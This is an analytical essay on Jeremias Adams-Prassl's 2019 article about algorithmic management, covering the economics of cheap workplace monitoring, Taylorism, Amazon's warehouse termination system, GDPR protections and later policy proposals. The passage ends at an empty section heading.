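# Jeremias Adams-Prassl's "What if Your Boss Was an Algorithm?" (2019) and the later debate on algorithmic management

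## The article's economic argument and its comparison with Taylorism

*What if your boss was an algorithm?* (2019) is a law article about algorithmic management, the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what managers do: hire workers, assign and monitor their tasks, rate them and dismiss them. Its author, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, is a professor of law at the University of Oxford and a fellow of Magdalen College. He had already written a book on the gig economy, where people get work job by job through an app or website, as Uber drivers do. The *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* accepted the article in June 2019 and published it that December in volume 41(1), where Adams-Prassl's text runs from page 123 to page 146. (The accepted manuscript in Oxford's repository bears the name Jeremias Prassl.)

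Adams-Prassl argued that AI in management was a harder problem for lawyers than the gig economy had been. He saw gig work as mostly a rebranding of older kinds of insecure work, which courts could largely deal with by enforcing existing law. But he thought software that makes management decisions would require "a fundamental rethink" of parts of employment law.

To specify which decisions he meant, Adams-Prassl used the term "employer function" from his earlier book *The Concept of the Employer* (2015). It covers any action that an employer has a right or a duty to take under an open-ended contract of employment, from hiring to dismissal. The book used the idea to work out who counts as an employer when the facts of a case fit no precedent. The 2019 article uses it more like a checklist. For hiring, Fama sold software that screened applicants' online presence. For daily management, Humanyze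 sold a badge with sensors that recorded whether the wearer was moving or talking, and who was nearby. For dismissal, a system at an Amazon warehouse generated termination notices automatically. Much of this evidence comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products, so it is better evidence of what employers could buy in 2019 than of how many had bought it.

### Managers before jobs

Adams-Prassl begins with forecasts of mass unemployment, which he doubts. In the 1930s John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be a temporary hardship on the way to prosperity. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that just under half of US employment was at high risk of automation in the near future. They expected the losses to fall on low-paid work in transport, offices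 and production, while managers were at low risk in their model.

Adams-Prassl counters this with two points from economics. The first is that when technology makes workers more productive, prices fall and real incomes rise, and people spend the difference on goods and services that require workers. The second is Polanyi's paradox, which the MIT economist David Autor named after Michael Polanyi's remark that "We know more than we can tell." Programmers can automate a task if they can write down its rules, but much ordinary work depends on judgement and common sense that even skilled people cannot spell out. Autor argued that this protects jobs at the bottom of the labour market as well as the top.

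Adams-Prassl reports Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's reply to the paradox, which is that machine learning doesn't need anyone to write down the rules. He answers them mostly with a list of mishaps: a robot vacuum cleaner that caught its sleeping owner's hair, and self-driving cars that could not cope with ice or faded road markings. Such evidence dates quickly. The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind noted in 2018 that economists who reason task by task have often underestimated machines. His example was driving, which Autor and two co-authors had judged in 2003 to be hard to automate. Adams-Prassl himself concedes that algorithms will reach every sector "in the long run".

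Adams-Prassl himself predicted that AI, rather than taking workers' jobs, would "first and foremost change their managers' daily routines", at first assisting human control of the workplace and eventually replacing it. He made the same forecast to legal practitioners in October 2019 in *AI-driven decision-making* (Adams-Prassl, 2019). He has kept to this view since, describing what is happening as "the automation of management itself" in *The algorithmic boss*, a later Oxford Faculty of Law feature on his research.

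Managing people takes a lot of tacit judgement, so Polanyi's paradox implies that managers should be at least as hard to automate as cleaners. The forecast therefore makes sense only if software can manage people by replacing that judgement with measurement, without copying what a good manager does. Whether an employer would want that depends largely on the cost of measurement.

### What cheap data does to a firm

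Adams-Prassl relies on the Oxford economist Abi Adams for the economics, and in the manuscript he thanks her for discussions "central" to this part of the article. Her *Technology and the labour market* (2018) surveyed the evidence on how technology would affect work in advanced democracies over the following 10 to 15 years. Adams-Prassl takes one theme from the survey, imperfect information, which means that employers and workers have to make decisions without knowing everything that matters to them. Imperfect information causes four problems, and cheap data eases each in a different way.

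Economists call the difficulty employers and workers have in finding each other "search frictions". Job websites match the two sides at little cost, and a gig platform does it within minutes by tracking where its workers are. Search frictions have almost certainly fallen, but the benefits are less clear. Equitable Growth's *How job-matching technologies can build a fairer and more efficient U.S. labor market* points out that, on the standard theory, unemployment should have declined as the internet spread, but it spiked twice instead. Two recessions account for the spikes, so this is weak evidence against the theory, but it suggests caution about inferring large social gains from a fall in the cost of information.

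Employers must also decide whom to hire, and applicants know more about their own skill and dedication than employers do. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, describes a similar problem. Buyers who cannot judge a car's quality offer an average price. That is too little for the owner of a good car and more than a bad one is worth, so good cars leave the market and the average falls further. In hiring, good workers end up with too little pay and bad ones with too much, and some firms may prefer to hire nobody. Software that ranks CVs, searches an applicant's online history or collects customers' ratings is meant to help employers distinguish good workers from bad ones.

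Rating data can reduce the lemons problem only if they help distinguish good workers from bad, and Adams-Prassl's own material gives a reason to doubt that they do. Ratings on gig platforms cluster near the top of the scale. Internal Uber documents from 2014 suggested that fewer than 3 per cent of drivers risked losing access to the app because their rating had fallen below 4.6 out of 5. Even if scores cost little to collect, they do little to solve the problem when nearly everyone has the same one.

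In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when anyone can buy labour on the market. He answered that it is much cheaper to hire people and tell them what to do than to look into a seller's background, check the quality and negotiate the price for each piece of work. Cheap data lowers both kinds of cost. A platform can do the checking, pricing and rating for very little, which makes buying labour by the job more attractive, but the same tools also make it cheaper to direct people inside a firm. Coase's theory does not determine which saving is larger. Adams-Prassl's argument does not depend on the answer, because finding out what a worker is doing costs less in both arrangements.

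The rest of the article depends on the remaining problem, which economists call moral hazard. Once hired, a worker may slacken when nobody is looking. The employer can accept the lost effort or pay somebody to watch. Its monitoring cost is what it spends to find out how a worker is performing.

An example with illustrative figures, which do not come from the article, shows why software changes this cost so much. Suppose a supervisor costs 40,000 a year and can watch 20 workers. Monitoring then costs 2,000 per worker however large the firm grows, because every 20 extra workers need another supervisor. Suppose instead that monitoring software has a fixed cost of 100,000 a year plus 20 for each worker. With *n* workers, the cost per worker is 100,000/*n* + 20.

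| Workers | Supervisors, cost per worker | Software, cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 5,020 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 30 |

Up to 50 workers, the supervisors are cheaper. Above that, the software is cheaper, and at 10,000 workers it costs 300,000 instead of 20 million. The comparison is too favourable to the software, since supervisors also train people and settle quarrels, and somebody still has to act on what the software records. But the gap at 10,000 workers is so wide that the software would still be cheaper after large corrections. Small employers can benefit too, because a vendor can spread the fixed cost over many customers. Ben Waber, the chief executive of Humanyze, imagined such a product for small businesses and called it "management in a box". He called the whole field people analytics, meaning the collection and statistical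 analysis of data about workers to guide or make management decisions.

If monitoring that used to cost 2,000 now costs 30, an employer is unlikely to keep the entire saving. It will probably monitor more things, more often. Adams-Prassl develops the argument in this direction, describing the near-term effect of automation as a "(re-)wiring of the firm", in which employers monitor and control work to a degree that was not possible before.

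### How good are the productivity figures?

Adams expected cheaper monitoring to raise productivity by limiting moral hazard, and Adams-Prassl quotes her two supporting cases at length. Evolv, a software company, claimed that its monitoring could improve productivity by at least 5 per cent in two-thirds of jobs, though Adams noted that nobody had independently verified this. Bank of America found that its staff worked better when they could take breaks together. After it let everyone do so, performance rose by 23 per cent and the stress in workers' voices fell by 19 per cent.

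MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) reports that Xerox, an Evolv customer, had 54,000 customer service agents and expected to replace 20,000 of them that year. Xerox's vice president for recruiting said that agents had been staying longer and performing 3 to 4 percentage points better since pilot tests of Evolv's software began two years earlier. That improvement is slightly below Evolv's own claim. Xerox was assessing software it had bought, so its account is not the independent check that Adams found missing.

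The Bank of America figures come from the company that made the badges, Waber's firm, which in 2014 was still called Sociometric Solutions. It tracked staff at one of the bank's call centres for three months, predicted that shared breaks would help, and measured the result itself. MIT News' *Moneyball for business* reported a productivity gain of 15 to 20 per cent, the same 19 per cent fall in stress, and a drop in staff turnover from 40 to 12 per cent. The 23 per cent figure seems to be a narrower measure. *Smart Sensor Can Quantify Employee Behavior*, from the American convenience stores' trade association NACS, applied it to call completion time and said the stress figure was based on tone of voice.

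Even at face value, the call-centre case does not support Adams-Prassl's argument, because it has almost nothing to do with moral hazard. The gain came from letting people rest together, not from anyone working harder because a manager could now see who was slacking. According to MIT News, the bank received only anonymous, aggregated results, so it could not have used them to catch anyone. The case is a good argument for studying how a workplace runs.

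Adams added two cautions, which have held up better than the figures. If software captures some parts of a job and misses others, workers will shift their effort towards the parts it captures. A call centre that counts calls per hour, for example, will get short calls, whether or not the callers' problems are solved. Monitoring can also increase stress, which may reduce productivity and drive people to leave. Evidence on this second point comes from researchers rather than vendors. For *Making call center jobs better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 call centre workers in an American union, the Communications Workers of America. Workers under more stress were absent more often and more likely to want to quit. Stress was lower where managers used monitoring data to develop people rather than to discipline them. These are correlations and cannot prove causes, but they suggest that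 the effect of monitoring depends heavily on how an employer uses the data, which a fall in the price of data does not determine.

### Taylorism, and whether it failed

Measuring every worker's performance sounds a lot like the approach of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who died in 1915. Taylor promoted what he called scientific management, which later writers call Taylorism. Engineers would study each task, often with a stopwatch, and work out the best way to do it. The worker would then receive written instructions, usually a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take.

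Adams-Prassl calls the expense of monitoring employees "one of the key reasons behind the failure" of Taylor's theories. Near the end of the article, he argues that Taylorism struggled because somebody had to measure each individual worker, whereas software can monitor one more employee at minimal cost. A program written in California can watch and sanction workers around the world in real time.

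His other claim is that algorithmic management is "not merely a return to (digital) Taylorism". In the introduction he gives two reasons, the kinds of data and the probabilistic patterns that machine learning finds in them. Later he adds a third, new forms of control. All three are real differences from Taylor's methods. Taylor's engineers recorded movements and times, while an employer can now collect keystrokes, location, tone of voice and who talks to whom, and combine these with information from outside work. Taylor wanted a fixed standard for each task, which a manager could read off a card. A machine-learning system looks for correlations, and the factors it uses are revised as more data arrive, so the standard may change within a week, and perhaps nobody can state it. Taylor gave explicit orders, but an app can steer people with ratings, prompts and incentives instead.

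The two claims are compatible. Software could lift the limit on Taylor's method and also do things that Taylor never thought of. But the first claim is historical, and Adams-Prassl supports it only by citing Taylor's own *Principles of Scientific Management*. Taylor wrote that book to promote the system, so it is an odd source for an account of why the system failed.

Some scholars deny that Taylorism failed. The best known, the American Marxist Harry Braverman, founded much of the modern debate about control at work. In *The Degradation of Work*, Braverman (1974) called it a "woeful misreading" to think that Taylorism had failed or that later schools of management had superseded it. Particular devices, such as Taylor's pay schemes, fell out of use. But he argued that the core of Taylorism was a transfer of knowledge, in which managers collect what workers know about their trade, move all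 the planning into an office, and use their monopoly of that knowledge to dictate each step of the work. By his account, this had become so normal in the design of jobs that nobody needed a separate name for it. If he is right, algorithmic management is the latest stage of a system that has succeeded.

Drawing on factory records, Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, found that scientific management in practice bore "only a superficial resemblance" to what Taylor and his followers described. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, reports that Taylor's immediate associates introduced the system in nearly 200 American businesses between 1901 and 1915, four-fifths of them factories. In a third of the factories, their work caused so much controversy that they never carried out time and motion studies.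 For at least half of the employees in these industrial companies, the work itself must have stayed the same. The improvements came overwhelmingly from fewer delays, better communication and incentive pay.

So the word "failure" is partly justified, if it means that few workers ever had their every movement measured and prescribed. But Nelson's reasons for the shortfall differ from Adams-Prassl's. He names the established interests of people who ran production in the old way, the money firms had already sunk in machinery, and the pressure on consultants to show quick savings to keep their clients. Workers also resisted time study, with strikes at the Watertown Arsenal and elsewhere, because they suspected that it would lead to lower rates of pay, and in many cases it did. The cost of installing the system played a part too, since Taylor thought a proper reorganisation took three or four years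 and few of his successors dared ask a client for that. But Nelson does not list the cost of watching workers afterwards among his reasons.

Taylor's methods also outlived him. Harrington Emerson, a consultant who broke with Taylor, had over 200 clients between 1907 and 1925, and his staff spent most of their time on time studies and incentive wages. General Motors and Westinghouse adopted Emerson's system. In 1918, according to American Heritage, Georges Clemenceau ordered French factories under the Ministry of War to apply Taylor's ideas. Nelson and Braverman would disagree about what survived, because Braverman treats control of the individual worker as central and Nelson denies that the individual worker was the experts' main concern. Neither gives much support to the view that Taylorism collapsed because monitoring was too expensive.

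The economic argument does not depend on that view. Employers will monitor more when monitoring gets cheaper, whatever happened in 1910. But the history does affect how far one should expect algorithmic management to go. If cost had been the main obstacle for Taylor, cheap software would leave little to prevent complete measurement. But if strikes, suspicion and entrenched interests did more to stop him, cheaper data does not remove those obstacles.

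Nelson's work also contains a precedent for Adams-Prassl's forecast, since Taylorism too changed the work of managers before it changed the work of many of the people under them. In the factory of the 1870s the foreman hired and fired, organised the work and ran what Nelson calls "a largely autonomous empire". Scientific management moved much of that discretion to the plant manager and to central rules, while a large part of the workforce carried on as before. The foreman's power still passed to someone whom a worker could identify. Adams-Prassl thinks that software may break this link between power and an identifiable person. He calls the result a control/accountability paradox, in which the employer gains control while it becomes harder to say who is responsible for how the software uses it.

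## How algorithmic management concentrates control and spreads responsibility

Adams-Prassl bases the paradox on company cases that range from hiring to dismissal. The software's role differs in each, and in some a person still made the decision.

Adams-Prassl's example for hiring is Fama's software, which screens applicants' posts for signs of "toxic behavior". BetaNews' *The surprising state of social media background checks in 2020* describes a Fama report of more than 340 pages on one applicant to a religious organisation. The software had flagged every tweet the applicant had liked that contained a four-letter word or mentioned alcohol, and had classed "trans" and "cis" as bad language. Someone at the organisation still had to interpret the report. Fama still sells screening and, in *Social Media Screening for Employment Because Behavior Matters*, offers to find "workplace-relevant misconduct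 signals" such as harassment and hate speech.

Adams-Prassl also cites a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because, he writes, it had begun "systematically to reject" women for engineering jobs. The original news report, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), was more modest. It described an experimental tool, in development since 2014, that gave applicants between one and five stars. By 2015 Amazon knew that the tool was not rating applicants for technical posts in a gender-neutral way, according to Arab News (2018), which carried the same story. The results were also close to random, and Amazon shut the project down. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, explains that the tool favoured résumés resembling those in its training data. It therefore marked down résumés containing the word "women's"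 and graduates of certain women's colleges. The case is good evidence that software can learn bias from past hiring, but weaker evidence that employers had handed hiring over to software by 2019.

In daily management, Humanyze used readings from its badges to map who communicated with whom, so that managers would no longer need surveys to find out how their teams worked. The company assured employees that it did not record what they said or did online, or track them in the bathroom. Adams-Prassl places such tools in a first wave of people analytics, in which software informed managers but left decisions to them, though he adds that nothing in the technology limits it to that role.

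Uber's ratings went further, because Uber attached consequences to them. The writer Tom Slee called a reputation system "the boss from hell", since it can fire people on a whim and without appeal. Adams-Prassl agrees that the real purpose of ratings was control. Nearly every driver scores well, but with a cut-off at 4.6 out of 5, even a well-meant four-star rating pulls a driver's average towards the cut-off. Ratings can therefore make drivers anxious to please even if they are a poor measure of who drives well. For a time, Uber also locked drivers out of the app for up to ten minutes if they kept refusing unprofitable rides.

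### The Baltimore warehouse

The case closest to a fully automated boss concerns dismissal. Amazon dismissed a worker from its Baltimore warehouse for missing productivity targets, and in 2018 the worker complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects American workers who act together over their conditions. The worker claimed that such activity was the real reason for the dismissal. A lawyer for Amazon replied in a letter, which *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made public.

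The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Two final written warnings, or six written warnings within a rolling 12 months, triggered a termination notice.

The NZ Herald, citing the letter, reports that the worker successfully appealed a first termination and went through retraining instead. A second notice arrived around Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, when the warehouse was at its busiest. Someone decided that it "was not a good week to terminate" and let the notice expire. Amazon dismissed the worker after a third notice. The worker had recently complained to human resources about a manager's "rude and disrespectful attitude", and said this complaint was the protected activity. Amazon's lawyer replied that the manager could not alter production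 rates and that the criteria were "entirely objective". The lawyer also supplied a list of around 300 other people dismissed in the same period.

The labour board did not rule on the dispute, because the worker withdrew the complaint. The NLRB's docket, *Amazon, Inc* (2018), lists a retaliation charge from Baltimore that appears to be this case. It was filed on 1 August 2018 and withdrawn with the board's approval on 13 September. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* dates the lawyer's letter to 4 September, nine days before the withdrawal.

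Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers at the site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The site had about 2,500 full-time workers in 2019, according to Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, which reproduces part of Lecher's report. If the workforce was the same size a year earlier, Amazon was firing about 11 per cent of it a year for inefficiency alone.

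Adams-Prassl quotes the rule about warnings but leaves out facts that make the system look less automatic. He reports Amazon's defence that local managers had "no input, control, or understanding" of the system's details. But Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process, and according to the lawyer's letter, managers could do so if a policy had been applied incorrectly. People had also stepped in twice in this worker's case. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, Amazon later disowned the letter, saying that its outside lawyer had been wrong, that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed workers, and that it was trying to correct the record with the labour board.

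Both versions are self-interested. The lawyer was answering a claim of retaliation and had good reason to make the process sound automatic, which would suggest that nobody had acted out of a grudge. Amazon issued its denial when newspapers were accusing it of letting robots fire people.

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) gives some evidence of how managers used such a system at another Amazon warehouse, JFK8 on Staten Island in New York. It covers "time off task", which includes any gap of at least five minutes in a worker's assigned work. Managers used software to find the "top offender" on each shift. They then had to ask that worker for an explanation, subtract any time for which there was a good reason, and draft a write-up for human resources to approve. A worker with 30 to 59 minutes received a first written warning, one with an hour or more received a final warning, and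 one with two hours in a single day could expect dismissal. The guidelines also contain the rule about two final warnings or six write-ups, and they let many workers appeal to a panel made up mostly of colleagues. They cannot establish what happened in Baltimore, but they show that people can do much of the work of applying the same rule after software identifies whom to question.

Discipline rates also varied widely between sites. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) gives Amazon's totals of "disciplines", meaning warnings, suspensions and dismissals, for the year to April 2020. Staten Island issued more than 13,000 to about 5,300 workers, or roughly 2.5 per worker. The rate was about 3.6 in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and about 1 in North Haven, Connecticut. The headcounts come from slightly different dates, and the sites may do different work.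 Even so, a gap this large would be surprising if the same software issued every warning without managers' input.

If the lawyer's letter was right, the case is good evidence that control had moved from the warehouse manager to whoever set the rates and wrote the rule. But it doesn't show that anyone was dismissed for reasons nobody could explain. The rule in the letter is a simple count that a worker could check herself. The productivity target was less visible, because Amazon calculated it with a "proprietary" metric, but somebody at Amazon could have explained that too.

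### Who answers for the decision?

Adams-Prassl starts his legal argument from a bargain central to employment law. An employer may direct its employees, and in return it must bear the cost of protecting them, for example by paying a minimum wage. Most legal systems therefore use control to decide who is an employer. When a manager gives an order or dismisses somebody, the law treats this as an act of the company, so the worker knows whom to sue.

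Employers have long tried to control workers without taking on an employer's legal duties. A company can describe its staff as self-employed in their contracts, or hire them through a subsidiary that is formally their employer. Both are legal devices for which courts have legal remedies. A court can disregard a sham clause and look at how people really work, and if a parent company has used a subsidiary fraudulently, the court can look past the subsidiary to the parent company. Adams-Prassl acknowledges that litigation is much messier in practice.

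Adams-Prassl considers algorithmic management "radically different" because obscurity is "inherent" in the technology, so a court has no false contract to set aside. The responsible party might be the employing company, the software's designers or whoever supplied contaminated training data, and he doubts that the traditional tools of employment law can always determine which.

However, an employer that installs a program and acts on its output has still dismissed the worker. Courts can attribute a manager's decision to the company without knowing exactly how the manager reached it, and Adams-Prassl does not explain why a program's output should be harder to attribute. In the Baltimore case, Amazon's lawyer did not blame the software. According to the letter, "Amazon terminated" the worker, as it had hundreds of others. If a vendor's product was faulty, the employer may have a claim against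 the vendor, but the worker need not wait for them to resolve it.

It may still be hard to prove that the dismissal was unlawful, and how hard depends largely on who has to prove what. In a British unfair dismissal case, the employer has to show its reason, so an employer that cannot say why its software picked someone will struggle to defend the dismissal. In a retaliation case, the dispute is over the employer's motive, and a score or a count of warnings gives the employer an innocent explanation. Amazon gave this kind of explanation in Baltimore, and again in 2022 when it dismissed two union organisers on Staten Island. An Amazon spokeswoman told reporters that one of them had missed his productivity goals and received five warnings since the previous summer, according to Fortune (2022).

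Workers may also struggle to get the records, even when the system is simple. Amazon fired Gerald Bryson from its Staten Island warehouse in April 2020, and the labour board took up his case. The board demanded the thousands of disciplinary notices issued there in a year. Amazon called this "unduly burdensome", Reuters reports, and instead handed over totals, along with scores of personnel files. The judge still found that Amazon had illegally fired Bryson for protesting about safety, and ordered his reinstatement. Amazon appealed, saying it had fired him for defaming a colleague.

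The paradox is therefore much more convincing as a claim about evidence than about liability. It is strongest when a company denies being an employer at all, because the worker then has to prove that the company controls their work.

### Data

Adams-Prassl considers possible legal responses under three headings: data, processing and control. He is most optimistic about data. By 2019 an employer could take screenshots at random intervals and record who phoned whom and for how long. Uber used drivers' iPhones to measure how sharply they braked. Fitness trackers added information that workers collected about themselves. Adams-Prassl feared that employers would link what people did at the weekend to their productivity on Monday morning, and that they could identify individuals by merging several anonymous datasets.

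Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an employer needs a legal ground for collecting any of this data. Consent is rarely a valid ground, because someone who depends on a job cannot easily refuse. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, took this view in its Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, which Adams-Prassl uses as his main guide. Employers will usually have to rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which does not automatically override employees' rights. They must first consider whether the processing is necessary, fair to employees, proportionate to the problem and transparent.

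The Working Party applied this test to particular tools. It thought an employer "very unlikely" to have a legal ground for recording keystrokes and mouse movements. It said employers may screen applicants' social media only as far as the job requires, must tell applicants about it, and should delete the data once it is clear that an applicant will not be joining. An EU employer would have trouble defending a 340-page file of liked tweets under this guidance. The Working Party also told employers to separate private from business use when they monitor employees' own devices. Adams-Prassl wonders how anyone could separate the two when people use one phone for both.

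He is less confident about discrimination law, which has traditionally depended on what caused an employer's decision, while machine learning finds correlations. His example is a taste for sugary drinks, which no law protects but which may be highly correlated with developing a disability in old age. An employer could dismiss people who like sugary drinks before any of them was disabled, and without its software using the word "disability".

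Causation is only part of the difficulty. Claims of indirect discrimination, which Americans call disparate impact, concern practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. They do not depend on the employer's motive, so a correlation can support them. The employer's defence may be the bigger obstacle, because the employer can argue that the same correlation makes the software useful for predicting performance. The sugary drinks case is harder still, since the people dismissed do not yet belong to the protected group. Adams-Prassl raises these problems without proposing a rule for them, and later researchers have developed them much further.

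### Processing

Older "expert systems" followed a decision tree that somebody had written, but a machine-learning system's criteria can keep changing. Adams-Prassl therefore concludes that the reason software dismissed a worker may no longer be relevant, or even discernible, a few days later.

An algorithmic decision can be hard to reproduce as well as hard to explain. An employer can solve the first problem by keeping a dated copy of the model and the data it used, then running the decision again. If that record is missing, it is because of how the employer chose to run the system. Repeating a decision does not explain it, though, because a complex model may give the same worker the same low score every time while nobody can say why. Better record-keeping would still help a worker who needs an expert to examine the system.

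In 2019 lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a broad reading, under which organisations would have to test whether they could make the logic of an automated decision legible to the person affected. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi found only a narrow "right to be informed" and warned that the law might prove "toothless". For a dismissed worker, this could be the difference between learning why the software chose her and learning only that her employer used such software and roughly how it worked. Adams-Prassl set out both positions without choosing between them. (Courts have since ruled on the question.)

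Wachter and other colleagues also proposed a way to explain a decision without revealing how the model works. The employer would tell the worker what would have changed the result, for example that she would have kept her job if she had scanned ten more items an hour. The researchers conceded that such an explanation cannot show whether a system is racially biased. For that, the worker would need to know how the software treated everyone else, and Adams-Prassl points out that giving her this information may conflict with her coworkers' privacy.

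Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Adams-Prassl says in a footnote that full automation of the kind in the Baltimore letter would be illegal in the EU because workers are entitled to a "human in the loop", a person who takes a real part in a decision that software prepares. In the main text he is more cautious and notes an exception for explicit consent, although consent counts for little at work.

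The Amazon cases show how much depends on the word "solely". If a Baltimore manager could stop a notice only when someone had misapplied the policy, the manager had little say, and the worker was dismissed unless the manager intervened. Managers who followed the Staten Island guidelines had much more say, since they questioned the worker and decided which excuses to accept.

Adams-Prassl considered most of the GDPR's other requirements in this area procedural. For example, an employer must carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing, but this requirement does not establish which dismissals are wrong. He saw more potential in Article 88, which lets member states make "more specific rules" for employment by law or collective agreement. But he found the wording curious, because EU employment directives usually allow countries to depart from the common standard only in ways "more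 favourable to employees".

### Control

An employer that manages by software can often avoid giving orders. Adams-Prassl relies here on Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark's study of Uber drivers, *Algorithmic labor and information asymmetries* (2016). They described a "soft control" that works through the app's design and through what Uber knows and drivers do not. For instance, a driver who tried to log off might see the message "Make more money, don't stop now!" next to the symbol for higher fares. Rosenblat and Stark thought Uber phrased such messages indirectly so they would not look like company policy.

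Adams-Prassl wants the legal idea of control to cover these techniques, which he thinks can achieve essentially the same result as an order. That seems too strong for the message alone, since a driver can ignore it and go home, and a customer might also offer an independent contractor more money at busy times. The ten-minute lockout is better evidence of control, because the driver who refused lost the chance to work.

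In *O'Connor v Uber* (2015), a case about whether Uber's drivers were employees, US District Judge Edward Chen found that Uber could use data from the app to observe drivers at any time, which "arguably" gave it "a tremendous amount of control" over how they worked. He quoted the philosopher Michel Foucault on how "a state of conscious and permanent visibility" keeps power working automatically. He was refusing Uber's request to decide the case without a trial, so he did not rule that the drivers were employees. But he assessed the monitoring with an existing legal test, which suggests that courts can recognise control by software without a new one.

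Foucault's point also fits Amazon's guidelines for Staten Island rather well. Amazon wrote there that it checked time off task less to write everyone up than to make workers aware of the checks, so that they "will own their own time".

Finally, Adams-Prassl expected software that disciplines workers in many countries to raise questions of jurisdiction that would need "intensive study". Amazon's practice appears to differ between countries. According to KUOW, Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company applied its productivity monitoring at all its North American fulfilment centres. But the NZ Herald understood that Amazon did not use automatically generated termination notices in Australia. The newspaper did not say whether Australian law was the reason.

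## How later research used, disputed and tested the article

The 2019 article left open most of the legal questions it raised. Adams-Prassl spent the following years working out answers, some of which other scholars disputed. Researchers also began to collect data on how employers use algorithmic management software.

### From diagnosis to proposals

In his first follow-up, *When Your Boss Comes Home*, Adams-Prassl (2020) argued that sending office workers home during the pandemic had given algorithmic management a "massive boost", because employers wanted to monitor people they could no longer see. The essay is mostly a shorter version of the 2019 article, with the same cases and the same question about who should be liable, but it puts more weight on choice. He wrote that legal and economic incentives determine whether technology supports decent work or threatens it.

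In 2019 Adams-Prassl doubted whether discrimination law could cope with software that finds correlations. He was more optimistic in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), where he, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that some common forms of algorithmic bias might be direct discrimination. Most lawyers treated biased software as indirect discrimination, which an employer can defend as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim, such as predicting performance. British and EU law generally allow no such defence for direct discrimination, except on grounds of age.

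Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, a criterion that affects almost only women. The argument is less useful to people dismissed for liking sugary drinks, because many of them will never develop a disability.

*Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl et al., 2023) then set out a "blueprint" of eight policy options. The five Oxford researchers wanted new rules only where existing law fell short, and they identified two gaps. One concerns privacy and information, because employers can collect more data, and more intimate data, while workers know little about what their employer collects or infers. For example, an employer might work out who is most likely to leave and pay those people more, so that colleagues with fewer options earn less.

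The other gap is a loss of human agency. Most firms buy their management software from other companies, so managers may not fully control or even understand the systems that guide their decisions. Workers and their representatives also have less say.

The eight options fall into bans, duties and rights:

| Type | Option | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Intrusive monitoring | No monitoring outside work, in private spaces or of talks with worker representatives; no use of data to manipulate emotions or predict union activity |
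| Ban | Automated dismissal | A person must take a meaningful part in every dismissal |
| Duty | Limited legal grounds | Employers may use a system only if the employment contract, a legal obligation or someone's vital interests require it, and only proportionately |
| Duty | Notice to individuals | Employers must tell applicants and workers what systems they use, with what inputs and weightings |
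| Duty | Notice to representatives | Representatives get the same information, plus individual workers' data if those workers consent |
| Duty | Impact assessment | Employers must assess the effects on working conditions every year and publish a redacted version |
| Right | Explanation and review | Workers can demand written reasons, a human review and the correction of errors |
| Right | Consultation | Representatives must have a hearing when the employer buys, configures or changes a system |

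The 2019 article mentioned the human in the loop mainly in a footnote. The blueprint has people before, in, after and above the loop, and applying it to the Baltimore warehouse shows how these roles differ. Before the loop, Amazon would have had to consult workers' representatives about its productivity metric and the rule on six warnings. In the loop, a person would have had to decide whether to dismiss the worker. After the loop, the worker could have demanded reasons and a review by someone able to reverse the decision. Above the loop, Amazon would have had to assess the whole system's effects on its workforce each year.

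The blueprint requires a person in the loop only for dismissals, out of concern that people who had to approve a large share of all decisions would end up rubber-stamping them. Another reason for explicitly banning automated dismissals was that Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and the blueprint's own limits on the legal grounds for processing data would push employers towards claiming that necessity.

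In 2019 Adams-Prassl asked which of several companies should be held responsible for a decision, whereas the blueprint mostly prescribes who must take part in making it. This would help a dismissed worker gather evidence, because they would have written reasons and a person to question. But none of the blueprint's eight options divides liability between the employer and its software supplier. This matters little to a dismissed worker, who can still sue the employer.

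Adams-Prassl has since grown more sceptical of general bans. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he asked whether a broad right to a human decision, like the one in Article 22, should exist at all. He thought that one rule could not suit consumer finance, health care and employment alike, and that human intervention sometimes makes matters worse. He still thought lawmakers could ban the automation of specific decisions, such as dismissal. The note is therefore consistent with the blueprint, but its position is very different from relying on Article 22 to make the Baltimore system illegal.

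Adams-Prassl's policy brief *Regulating AI at Work* (June 2026) keeps the eight options almost unchanged but gives more space to the possible benefits. BT, the British telecoms company, asked its repair staff and others to help design software that assigns jobs. According to the brief, BT made the savings it had hoped for and the staff kept some say over their schedules. The brief also lists existing laws as models, but it repeatedly cites California's AB-1651 as "employment law", whereas the blueprint correctly called it a bill.

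### Who used the article, and for what

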